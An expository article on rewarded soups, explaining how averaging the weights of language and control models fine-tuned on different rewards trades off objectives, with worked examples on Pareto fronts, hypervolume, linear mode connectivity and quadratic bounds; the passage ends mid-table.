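# Model soups for several rewards: averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from one starting model

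## What it means to average fine-tuned models, and what several rewards add

A model soup is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for any input, are the averages of the corresponding weights in several other networks. Averaging unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, but averaging can work well when the networks are copies of one starting model, each trained a little further in a different way. Researchers first made model soups to improve accuracy on a single task. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rewarded soup, in which developers train each copy on a different reward, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then average the copies in whatever proportion suits the user. If this works, developers can adjust the trade-off between rewards after training instead of fixing it beforehand.

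### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights with narrower data or a narrower aim. The first round is often instruction tuning, in which the model learns to do what users ask by training on example requests and answers. The starting model of a soup has usually been instruction-tuned.

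Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then shapes the answers further. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what users want, and any mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Some proxy rewards don't involve human judges. For image captions, researchers often use BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a caption shares with reference captions.

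A model trained hard to raise a score can drift into strange text that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. They also save memory with LoRA adapters. They freeze a weight matrix W and train a small update to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 64, they train about 524,000 numbers instead of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would change.

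### Many runs on one task

Fine-tuning depends on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the number of passes through the data. Nobody can choose them perfectly in advance, so the usual practice is to try many combinations, keep the model that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked whether the discarded models could still be useful, and tried two simple ways of including them in an average of the models' weights.

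The uniform soup gives every model an equal share, so a few bad runs can spoil the average. To guard against this, the greedy soup ranks the models by accuracy on a validation set, starts with the best one and works down the list, keeping each further model only if the accuracy of the average does not fall. The greedy soup can therefore never do worse than the best single model on the validation data, though it might on new data.

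The main test was ImageNet, a standard benchmark for classifying photographs. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision model, ViT-G, 58 times. The greedy soup kept 14 of the 58 models and reached 90.94% accuracy, against 90.72% for the single model that did best on the validation set. The gain of 0.22 points was small but statistically significant, and the soup slightly beat the previous record of 90.88%. Because the soup is still one network, it takes no longer to run than any of the 14 models in it. On five other test sets, whose images differ from the training photographs in ways such as being sketches or showing odd viewpoints, average accuracy rose from 84.38% to 85.02%.

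The greedy step improved ImageNet accuracy in a second experiment, with 72 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP. The best single model scored 80.38%, the uniform soup 79.97%, and the greedy soup, which used only five of the models, 81.03%. Wortsman and colleagues saw averaging fail mainly between models fine-tuned at a high learning rate. On the five unusual test sets, however, the uniform soup did best of the three, with 51.45% against 50.75% for the greedy soup and 47.83% for the single model. Averaging the models' outputs, called ensembling, gave 81.19% on ImageNet but required running every model on every image.

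All these models were fine-tuned for the same task and compared on a single metric. This no longer holds when copies of the starting model are fine-tuned on different rewards.

### Two rewards and no single best model

Preference weights, written μ, are the shares that a user gives to each reward; they are non-negative and sum to 1. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a model to read these weights from its prompt and show how it answers when asked which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, geese and turkeys. At equal weights, it adds advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

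For a user with preference weights μ, the value of a model is the weighted sum Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is its score on reward i. This is a simplification, and Rame and colleagues concede that a weighted sum cannot express every kind of human preference. It does make the trade-offs easy to calculate. Take four invented models with scores out of 10:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Value at μ = (0.5, 0.5) | Value at μ = (0.9, 0.1) |
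|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7.4 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B scores higher than D on both rewards, or "dominates" it, so no user has a reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, each gains on one reward only by losing on the other, and these three make up the Pareto front. Which of them is best depends on how the user weights the rewards. B is best at equal weights, and A is best for someone who puts nine tenths of the weight on helpfulness.

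Hypervolume summarizes a whole front as one number. Each model covers the rectangle between its own scores and a reference point that is worse than every model, here (0, 0). The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. A covers 8 × 2 = 16. B adds a strip 7 wide between heights 2 and 7, which is 35, and C adds 2 × 1 = 2, so the total is 53. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside B's. Without B, D would join the front and the total would fall to 44.

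The measure is popular because a set of models that dominates another always has a higher hypervolume. Only measures of this family have that property, according to Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*. (They define it for quantities to be minimised, so their reference point lies above the front.) Its weakness is that the choice of reference point can change which set wins. In a small example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of solutions wins by 44 to 40, then loses by 48 to 49 after the reference point moves. Lee and colleagues place theirs slightly below the worst score that any of the compared methods obtained on each reward, so a single bad method can shift it. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable. Rame and colleagues use the opposite convention and measure the area above the front, up to an ideal point, so lower numbers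 are better. With an ideal point at (10, 10) and the box starting at zero, a front with a hypervolume of 53 would score 100 − 53 = 47.

### Why mixing the rewards needs a run for every user

The direct way to serve a user is mixed-reward training: fix μ, then fine-tune the model on the weighted sum of the rewards. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) has the objective in a general form,

Σᵢ μᵢ · (expected reward i) − (penalty for moving away from the reference model),

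where the penalty does the job of the KL term. In theory this is a sound method. If training finds the true maximum of the weighted sum and all the μᵢ are positive, the result has to lie on the Pareto front, since any model that was better on one reward and no worse on the others would have had a higher sum.

Because μ is part of the training objective, changing it changes the weight updates at every step, and there is no way to convert a finished network from one compromise to another. Each preference therefore needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. A coarse grid of runs may not be enough, because a small change in preferences can change the best solution a great deal, as Rame and colleagues note, citing earlier work. A grid in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four.

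Lee and colleagues measured the GPU time needed to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion weights for two rewards. Eleven mixed-reward runs took 101.94 GPU-hours, while the two runs for a rewarded soup took 18.53. Each run took about 9.3 GPU-hours in both cases, so the soup used less GPU time only because it needed fewer runs.

### The rewarded-soup recipe

Rame and colleagues move the mixing from the rewards to the weights. Their recipe has three steps.

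1. **Train one expert per reward.** Every run begins from the same starting model, and the only thing that changes from run to run is the reward. For N rewards this gives N experts with weights θ₁, …, θ_N.
2. **Choose the averaging coefficients.** These are shares λ₁, …, λ_N, non-negative and summing to 1. The developer draws many sets of shares, forms the average Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ for each, lets each averaged network answer some validation prompts, and keeps the λ whose answers score highest on the user's own reward. This takes no further training.
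3. **Run the average.** The chosen Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ is an ordinary network of the ordinary size, so its running cost does not depend on the number of experts.

In the summarisation experiments, the starting model was an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7b, and the experts were LoRA adapters. One reward scored how complete a summary was, and the other how faithful it was to the article. For a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness expert's summary mentioned killings of suspected vampires and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy had declared. The faithfulness expert produced only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." Averages of the two experts produced grammatical summaries, which lost most of the details as λ moved towards the faithfulness expert.

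A rewarded soup, like an ordinary soup, averages the weights of models fine-tuned from one starting point. Its models are trained with the same hyperparameters on different objectives, whereas those in an ordinary soup share an objective and differ in their hyperparameters. A rewarded soup also gives its models unequal shares that the user can reset at any time, while the shares in an ordinary soup are normally equal and fixed for all users. Averaging several runs on one reward serves a different purpose, which is mostly to smooth out the luck of individual runs. When Rame and colleagues tried it on image captions, it uncovered only a small part of the front.

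λ sets how much each expert counts in the weight average, and μ sets how much each reward counts for a user. Giving an expert 30% of the average may not produce the compromise that a user with a 30% preference for its reward would want. Rame and colleagues suggest setting λ equal to μ as a shortcut when μ is known, and Lee and colleagues do so when they use rewarded soups as a baseline. The shortcut doesn't affect a front drawn by sweeping λ from 0 to 1, because the same averaged networks appear either way. If the evaluation instead scores the soup on each user's own μ, the shortcut can give a lower score than choosing λ on validation data would.

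### The two working hypotheses

Whether the recipe gives good compromises depends on two conditions. Rame and colleagues call them working hypotheses, since they had experiments and a proof for a simplified case but no general guarantee. The first reads

Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ), for every reward k and every choice of λ.

The left side is the averaged network's score on reward k, and the right side is the average of the experts' scores on that reward, weighted by the same shares. Linear mode connectivity is the finding that performance does not collapse along the straight line between two models' weights. The condition extends this from one measure of performance to several rewards at once.

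The first hypothesis is weaker than it looks. If the experts are A and C from the table, with equal shares, the right-hand side is 5 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. A user could get the same scores, on average, without any soup by tossing a coin for each prompt to choose between A and C. The hypothesis is only that the averaged network scores at least this well. It could still have been false, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and the average of two good networks could have produced gibberish.

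The second hypothesis is much stronger:

the set of all averages {Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ} is a Pareto coverage set of the rewards.

In words, for every combination of scores on the Pareto front, some λ gives a network that achieves it. If this holds, then for every μ, some λ makes the soup the best available model for that user. Better data or a better algorithm would move the front, so Rame and colleagues limit "available" to weights that the same fine-tuning procedure could reach. Even that front is unknown for a real network, so they test the second hypothesis by comparing soups with models from mixed-reward training.

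The second hypothesis does not follow from the first, because the first compares the soup only with its own experts. Suppose D in the table is the equal average of A and C. D scores 6 on both rewards, above the 5 that the first hypothesis requires. But if mixed-reward training can produce B, which scores 7 on both, D is not on the front.

The same thing happens with very well-behaved rewards. Imagine a network with just two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

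R₁ = −(4x² + y²) and R₂ = −((x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)²).

The first expert sits at (0, 0) and the second at (1, 1). Each scores 0, the maximum, on its own reward and −5 on the other. Their equal average, (0.5, 0.5), scores −1.25 on both rewards, above the −2.5 that the first hypothesis requires. But the point (0.2, 0.8) does better, scoring −0.8 on both. R₁ depends mainly on x and R₂ mainly on y, so the best compromise keeps x close to the first expert's value and y close to the second's. A soup cannot reach this point because it uses one λ for all the weights, which moves x and y together.

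Real networks can show a similar gap. In a captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues added a model trained on mixed rewards to the average of the two experts, and the front improved. They took this as a sign that their second hypothesis has limits.

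## Measurements along the straight line between two fine-tuned models

To test the first hypothesis, one can average two experts' weights at several values of λ between 0 and 1 and evaluate each averaged network on the same test data. If performance drops at some point between the experts, the line has a barrier. Much of the evidence is older than rewarded soups and comes from networks judged on a single measure, such as classification error.

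### How to size a barrier

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line. They calculated the barrier by subtracting the mean error of the two endpoints from the highest error on the line. If both endpoints misclassify 10% of images and the worst model on the line misclassifies 40%, the barrier is 30 percentage points. They treated anything below 2 points as no barrier, to allow for noise.

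The formula suits endpoints that are about equally good, but experts trained on different rewards each score well on their own reward and worse on the other's. For example, the invented models A and C from the earlier table score 8 and 2 on helpfulness. If helpfulness falls in a straight line from A to C, the endpoint mean is 5 and the lowest point is 2, so the formula gives a barrier of 3 even though there is no dip.

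A better yardstick is the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, define the barrier this way:

max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B) ],

where L is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Put a reward in place of the loss, reverse the signs, and a barrier of zero on every reward is exactly the first hypothesis for two experts.

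### Shared early training

Frankle and colleagues wanted to know when the outcome of training becomes settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps and made two copies. They finished training each copy with a different random data order and different random image distortions, then looked for a barrier between the two trained models.

With k = 0, the copies shared only their random initial weights. Error along the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, where it rose by less than a percentage point. A little shared training removed the barrier:

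| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.5% of the run |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests and trained every copy for a full-length run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first version, so the pattern came from the shared training before the split.

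Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a very long stretch of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found that such models stayed in one basin, a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. The models were close together in their weights and computed similar features. According to the survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), networks trained from random weights ended up in different basins, farther apart, and made different mistakes.

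### Why independently trained networks do not average

Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the network's weights without changing the function it computes. Averaging two networks combines their weights position by position, so it can mix neurons that have unrelated roles.

A network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons is enough to show the damage averaging can do. Each neuron passes on a positive signal and turns a negative one into zero, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. If the input weights are 1 and −1, the output is |x|. If they are −1 and 1, the neurons are swapped and the output is still |x|. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives input weights of 0 and 0, so the output is 0 for every x.

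A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and nothing makes two independent runs settle on the same one. Some researchers therefore reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three algorithms for this, which removed the barrier between independently trained large ResNets. The barrier remained for thin networks, which have few neurons per layer. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, are harder to align because they have other interchangeable parts besides neurons. Tran and colleagues describe how to reorder a transformer's attention heads, or transform some of the matrices inside a head in ways that cancel out.

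Averaging more than two networks adds another difficulty. *Git Re-Basin* and similar work aligned networks in pairs, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that pairwise alignment is weaker than finding one ordering of a network's neurons that suits all the other networks at once.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly observe linear connectivity in two settings, when models share early training and when one model's neurons are reordered to match the other's. Rewarded soups rely on shared training. Every expert inherits the starting model's neurons in the same order, and averaging works as long as fine-tuning doesn't change what those neurons do. Rame and colleagues considered adding a reordering step, but in 2023 they judged its results so far to be only moderate.

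### One pretrained model, several basins

A shared pretrained model does not guarantee connectivity. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found counterexamples among text classifiers on all three tasks they studied. Many researchers had by then assumed that connectivity was guaranteed, but the evidence came almost entirely from image classification.

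The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers were many copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a new output layer. The classifiers did similarly well on ordinary test sentences but differed on trick questions. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", but a classifier that only checks for shared words will predict that it does.

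Juneja and colleagues interpolated between the five classifiers that did best on such questions and the five that did worst. They found no barrier between two good classifiers or between two bad ones, but loss on the ordinary test sentences rose sharply between a good classifier and a bad one. They then grouped all the classifiers by the barriers between them, and the groups matched the classifiers' strategies. One group was sensitive to sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words.

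More training did not generally bring the groups together. On a second task, detecting paraphrases, some classifiers near the boundary moved into the larger group, but those well inside either group became more firmly part of it.

This is a problem for rewarded soups, because if two runs that differ only in random seed can end up in different basins, two runs with different rewards might do so more easily. The result may apply less to RLHF, though, because each classifier had its own randomly initialised output layer, while a language model fine-tuned with RLHF normally keeps the output layer it already has. The classifiers therefore did not share all their starting weights. Juneja and colleagues varied the output layer and the data order together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

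They also found that three classifiers from the same group could have low loss along all three sides of the triangle between them but a small barrier in the middle. A soup of three or more experts lies in the interior rather than on a side, so a developer needs to test averages of all the experts as well as averages of pairs.

### Different rewards and longer training

Fine-tuning on different rewards systematically tends to move the experts' weights apart, and longer training leaves more time for this to happen. Rame and colleagues tested the effect of longer training by doubling it, from two passes through the data to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for image captions. They plotted the soup's front at several points during training, and the averaged models stayed good throughout. They concluded that a shared pretrained starting point is the only condition for connectivity.

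The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it covers only two tasks and one doubling. The summarisation experts were also LoRA adapters, which restrict how the weights can change, and most captioning runs froze the part of the network that processes images. Rame and colleagues expect problems when rewards are fully opposed, since the experts might then end up too far apart to remain connected. In that case, a shared starting point would not be enough to keep them connected.

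*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned a motion-generation model twice, once to produce adversarial scenarios and once to produce realistic ones. Averages of the two models' weights also scored above the chord between the two models' own scores.

### A failure on a simulated cheetah

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LEMUR* with MO-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. LEMUR is their method for learning a set of compromise policies (networks that control the robot) from the preferences of several teachers. They tried weight averaging as an alternative that takes less compute. The two teachers conflict only mildly. Teacher A puts a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on saving energy, and teacher B does the reverse.

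Adikari and colleagues trained two policies, one per teacher, from a shared initialization and averaged their weights. They then measured the return (the total reward over an episode) by each teacher's true standards. The figures are means and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Share of B's policy (λ) | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2332.0 ± 548.9 | 1485.3 ± 359.7 |
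| 0.4 | 1029.0 ± 41.7 | 635.9 ± 27.5 |
| 0.5 | 819.6 ± 65.0 | 497.8 ± 44.1 |
| 0.6 | 896.4 ± 180.3 | 546.2 ± 119.1 |
| 0.8 | 2428.1 ± 299.1 | 1547.7 ± 195.3 |

The table leaves out the two original policies, so the barrier over the whole line is unknown, but returns clearly dip between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8. Linear interpolation between the returns at those two points gives about 2,380 for teacher A and 1,517 for teacher B at the midpoint, and the averaged policy's returns were roughly a third of those values. There is also hardly any trade-off between the teachers. Their returns fall and rise together, and teacher A's return was about as high with 80% of B's policy as with 80% of A's.

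The weight-averaged policies also compare badly with LEMUR's own. Adikari and colleagues score a compromise as two thirds of the worse-off teacher's return plus one third of the other's. LEMUR's best compromise scored 4,886. The same formula applied to the mean returns in the table gives about 1,841 at λ = 0.8 and 605 at the midpoint. LEMUR's score is inflated because it comes from the best episode across a whole set of policies, but that is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap at the midpoint.

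Rame and colleagues had successfully averaged control policies for a simulated humanoid, using one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised large movements. The main difference is probably where the policies started. They first trained a single policy for 500 million simulation steps on a standard running reward, whose penalty for large movements lay between those of the two later rewards. They then fine-tuned a copy of it on each reward for 100 million steps, so the two experts trained separately for only a sixth of their total training. The averaged policies scored above the chord, and the results changed little when the researchers varied the learning rate and other settings.

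For the cheetah, Adikari and colleagues mention a shared initialization but no earlier training on the task. LEMUR begins with an exploration phase, but its stated purpose is to collect varied experience for the later stages. If the two policies started from random weights, each had to learn to run on its own, and the experiment resembles the k = 0 case of Frankle and colleagues, in which sharing random initial weights did almost nothing to prevent a barrier. The LEMUR result would then not contradict rewarded soups, because Rame and colleagues say that connectivity fails when training starts from scratch.

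The explanation fits the results, but neither team tested it. The experiments also used different robots and different reinforcement learning algorithms, and the cheetah's rewards were learned from comparisons while the humanoid's were written by hand. A direct test would train one cheetah policy to run, fine-tune a copy of it for each of the two teachers, and average their weights.

### Recent measurements on language models

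*Diffract* (2026) suggests that the amount of shared training matters for language models too. It took language models at different stages of pretraining, trained copies further on separate domains such as mathematics, code and general text, and averaged them in pairs. When the models had seen only 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before the split, the averages scored below the chord. At 400 billion tokens they were roughly on it. At 4 trillion they were above it, slightly for a model with 1 billion weights and clearly for one with 7 billion. Today's starting models have usually had long pretraining, which favors soups.

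Reinforcement learning does not seem to create a barrier by itself. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares language models tuned with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that grades each answer against others to the same prompt, and models tuned with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The researchers trained on a sequence of tasks and found no significant barrier between the two models at any checkpoint. Averages often matched or beat both endpoints. But the researchers tested only three points between the endpoints, so they could have missed a narrow barrier. The two models also differed in training algorithm rather than in what they were rewarded for.

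*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning merge better than models from other kinds of post-training, whatever the merging method or base model. One proposed reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just generated, which may reduce conflict between updates for different tasks.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) is the one report of a sharp barrier, but the result is hard to interpret. The researchers trained LoRA adapters on reasoning problems with several methods and measured how much probability the averaged models gave to the correct answer. Some pairs changed smoothly from one endpoint to the other. The barrier appeared between a method called RIFT and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The three losses listed for that stretch, 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64, keep rising,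 so they show no peak that is worse than both ends. If the middle loss was measured at the midpoint, it is about 0.8 above the chord, which is a real bump but small compared with the total rise of 4.8. The DPO model also wrote much longer solutions, with a median of 5,100 characters against 1,100, and its loss was inflated because the test asked for the answer immediately after the question. The researchers acknowledge the length problem but still think that averaging destroys the solution.

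Long training looks riskier than the doubling test suggested. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measures the loss barrier between LoRA experts as they train past the point of overfitting. The barrier grew steadily but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference training length. The researchers think the adapters' low rank keeps the experts inside the pretrained model's basin. They used the endpoint-mean formula, so some of the measured barrier may come from a difference in loss between the experts rather than a bump in the loss along the line.

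Averaged models can get worse well before a large barrier appears. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training language experts for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their accuracy on their own tasks from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4% with every method tested. Language models with up to 3 billion weights and image models showed the same pattern. These experts learned different tasks rather than different rewards, and some of the merging methods do more than average the weights. Even so, the expert that performs best alone may not be the best one to include in a soup.

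Connectivity does not require LoRA. Rame and colleagues also found that averaging worked well when they trained every layer of a captioning network, and their humanoid experiment did not use adapters. But those networks are small by current standards, and all their tests on LLaMA used LoRA. None of the experiments above combines a large language model, full fine-tuning, long reinforcement learning and conflicting rewards, the case that would matter most to a frontier model developer.

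Distance from the starting model is the usual explanation for these effects, but most of the studies vary training length and don't measure distance directly. The direction of the weight changes also matters. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the weight changes of agents trained with reinforcement learning on different tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated apps. The changes affected many of the same weights but were nearly orthogonal, so they did little to reinforce or cancel each other. If two changes are exactly orthogonal and equally large, the midpoint is only 1/√2, or about 71%, as far from the starting model as either fine-tuned model. Averaging then moves back towards weights that are known to work, which may partly explain why it does so little harm.

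### No barrier does not mean the best compromise

A soup can beat the chord and still do worse than a model off the line, as the invented model D does. Measurements along the line therefore cannot confirm the second hypothesis, however many there are.

*Diffract* reports such a shortfall in real networks. With 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the averages of the 7-billion-weight models were clearly above the chord, the best result a connectivity test can give. Training one model directly on a mixture of the two domains still gave better results at every model size and amount of pretraining tested. The models differed in their training data rather than their rewards, so the shortfall may be a different size in RLHF.

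The AppWorld agents did learn from rewards, and *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* reports no statistically detectable difference between the merged specialists and a single agent trained on all the tasks together. Joint training could still have a small advantage, because the benchmark scores are too noisy to show a difference of one or two tasks. The specialists' tasks also came from a single benchmark and did not conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness can.

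## Mathematical analysis of when averaging is optimal

Experiments can compare a soup only with existing models, so they can't measure how far it is from the best possible compromise. Measuring that requires a case simple enough to solve exactly. Rame and colleagues solved the case of quadratic rewards, which fall off with the square of the distance from their maximum. Any smooth reward is roughly quadratic near its maximum, so the results are a reasonable guide as long as fine-tuning changes the weights only a little.

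### Rewards that fall off equally in every direction

In the simplest version, each reward falls off equally in every direction around its expert:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

The curvature ηᵢ is a positive number that sets how steeply reward i falls, and θᵢ is the exact maximum, which training is supposed to have found. For a user with preference weights μ, the best model maximises Σᵢ μᵢRᵢ(θ). The gradient of this sum is zero where

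Σᵢ μᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0, which gives θ = Σᵢ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σᵢ μᵢηᵢ.

The best model is therefore an average of the experts, with each λᵢ proportional to μᵢηᵢ. Each user has a soup that is exactly optimal, so the second hypothesis holds.

However, the shortcut λ = μ is right only if the curvatures are equal. Suppose two experts are one unit apart, with curvatures of 1 and 4, and a user weights both rewards equally. The products μᵢηᵢ are 0.5 and 2, so the right shares are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaged over the two rewards, the even split falls 0.625 short of the maximum, compared with 0.4 for the right shares. The even split is best for a user with preference weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

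Curvature also depends on the reward's units. Reward models score answers on arbitrary scales, and multiplying a reward by 4 multiplies its curvature by 4. A developer can easily make this mistake by setting λ = μ without first putting the rewards on comparable scales.

### Curvature that depends on the direction

Real rewards depend more on some weights than on others. For two rewards, Rame and colleagues give each weight j its own curvature, η₁ʲ under the first reward and η₂ʲ under the second. Write μ for the preference weight on the second reward and λ for the second expert's share of the soup. Setting the gradient to zero now gives a separate ideal share for every weight in the network:

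λʲ = μη₂ʲ / ((1 − μ)η₁ʲ + μη₂ʲ).

A soup has to use a single λ for every weight. In the two-weight network from the first section, the experts are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the curvatures are (4, 1) for the first reward and (1, 4) for the second. At μ = 0.5 the ideal share is therefore 0.2 for x and 0.8 for y, which is why the point (0.2, 0.8) did better than the even average in that section. Its mean loss is 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the even average, which is the best soup, and 2.5 for either expert alone. Averaging therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over a single expert, and its mean loss is 0.45 above the minimum.

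The gap between the best soup and the best model is

Σⱼ pⱼ(λ − λʲ)², where pⱼ = ((1 − μ)η₁ʲ + μη₂ʲ)(θ₁ʲ − θ₂ʲ)².

The gap measures how widely the ideal shares are spread around the soup's λ. A weight counts for more if the rewards are sensitive to it or if the experts' values for it are far apart. In the example, both weights have p = 2.5 and an ideal share 0.3 away from λ, so the gap is 2 × 2.5 × 0.3² = 0.45.

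Rame and colleagues' Lemma 3 puts an upper limit on the gap. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures at any weight, whichever reward is the steeper one there. Let Δ₁ be the amount by which the first reward falls between its own expert and the other expert, and Δ₂ the same for the second reward. If both equal Δ, the limit is

gap ≤ Δ · μ²(1 − μ)²(M − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ)(M − 1)² + M).

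With M = 4 and Δ = 5, this comes to exactly 0.45, so the example is as bad as an M of 4 allows. At equal preferences the best soup has a mean loss of Δ/4, and the limit simplifies to Δ(M − 1)²/(4(M + 1)²):

| M | Largest possible gap | Share of the soup's loss that a better model could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.028 Δ | 11% |
| 4 | 0.09 Δ | 36% |
| 10 | 0.167 Δ | 67% |
| no limit | 0.25 Δ | 100% |

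The case in the last row can arise even in a simple example. Suppose the starting model is (0, 0), the first reward depends only on x and peaks at x = 1, and the second depends only on y and peaks at y = 1. Training then produces experts at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best model is (1, 1), which maximizes both rewards, but the even average is (0.5, 0.5), which keeps only half of each expert's change. A developer can reach the best model by adding the two changes to the starting model instead of averaging them.

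M is a pessimistic measure for a large network because one extreme weight among billions is enough to make it large. The gap depends on the spread over all the weights, so it can be small even when M is large.

The formulas also assume that each weight affects the reward independently of the others, which is false for real networks. Rame and colleagues note that it is enough for the two rewards' Hessians (their matrices of second derivatives) to share the same axes. With only two rewards, even this isn't necessary, because a linear change of coordinates can make any two such Hessians diagonal at once, and an average remains an average in the new coordinates. M is then the largest curvature ratio in any direction.

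### What a test along the line can reveal

On the line between the experts, the first reward's loss is λ²Δ₁ and the second's is (1 − λ)²Δ₂. Linear interpolation between each reward's losses at the two experts gives λΔ₁ and (1 − λ)Δ₂. These values are never smaller than the actual losses, so the first hypothesis always holds for rewards of this kind. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) proves a similar inequality for any number of models fine-tuned from one starting model. Under a local quadratic approximation of the loss with no downward curvature, the averaged model's loss never exceeds the weighted average of the separate models' losses.

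M does not appear in either formula, so two pairs of experts can give identical results in a connectivity test even when one pair's soups are optimal and the other's are far from optimal. This is why a line without a barrier is such weak evidence for the second hypothesis.

The formulas also give the best λ for a given user:

λ = μΔ₂ / ((1 − μ)Δ₁ + μΔ₂).

A developer can calculate this value from the two experts' scores on the two rewards, without testing any averages. Using it corrects the error from setting λ = μ, but only to the extent that the quadratic model is accurate.

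Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example that shows why it helps to separate that error from the limits of averaging itself. Their rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²,

with experts at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For equal preferences the best model is (2, −0.6), while λ = μ gives (2, 0). Xie and colleagues conclude that merging separately trained experts by preference weights does not reliably come close to the optimum. The mean losses are 2.6 for the best model and 3.5 for their soup. But Δ₁ is 8 and Δ₂ is 20, so the formula gives λ = 0.71, and the soup with that share has a loss of 2.86. About 70% of the shortfall comes from the shortcut, and only the rest from averaging.

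Removing the rest would take a separate λ for each weight. Rame and colleagues suggest estimating these from the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature, but they consider the matrix hard to compute for networks with billions of weights. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) gives conditions under which such curvature-aware merging gains nothing over plain averaging. One is that all the tasks have the same curvature, and another is that differences in curvature are uncorrelated with differences in how fine-tuning moved the weights.

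### How far to trust the quadratic model

The quadratic model gets less accurate as the weights move farther. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) measures this error on 20 random problems, each with two tasks and a non-quadratic loss. The researchers trained each task to its exact minimum, added s times the other task's weight change, and compared the actual rise in loss with the rise predicted from the curvature.

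| Multiple of the other task's change (s) | Median error | Error exceeded in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% | 34% |
| 1 | 22% | 62% |
| 2 | 38% | 69% |

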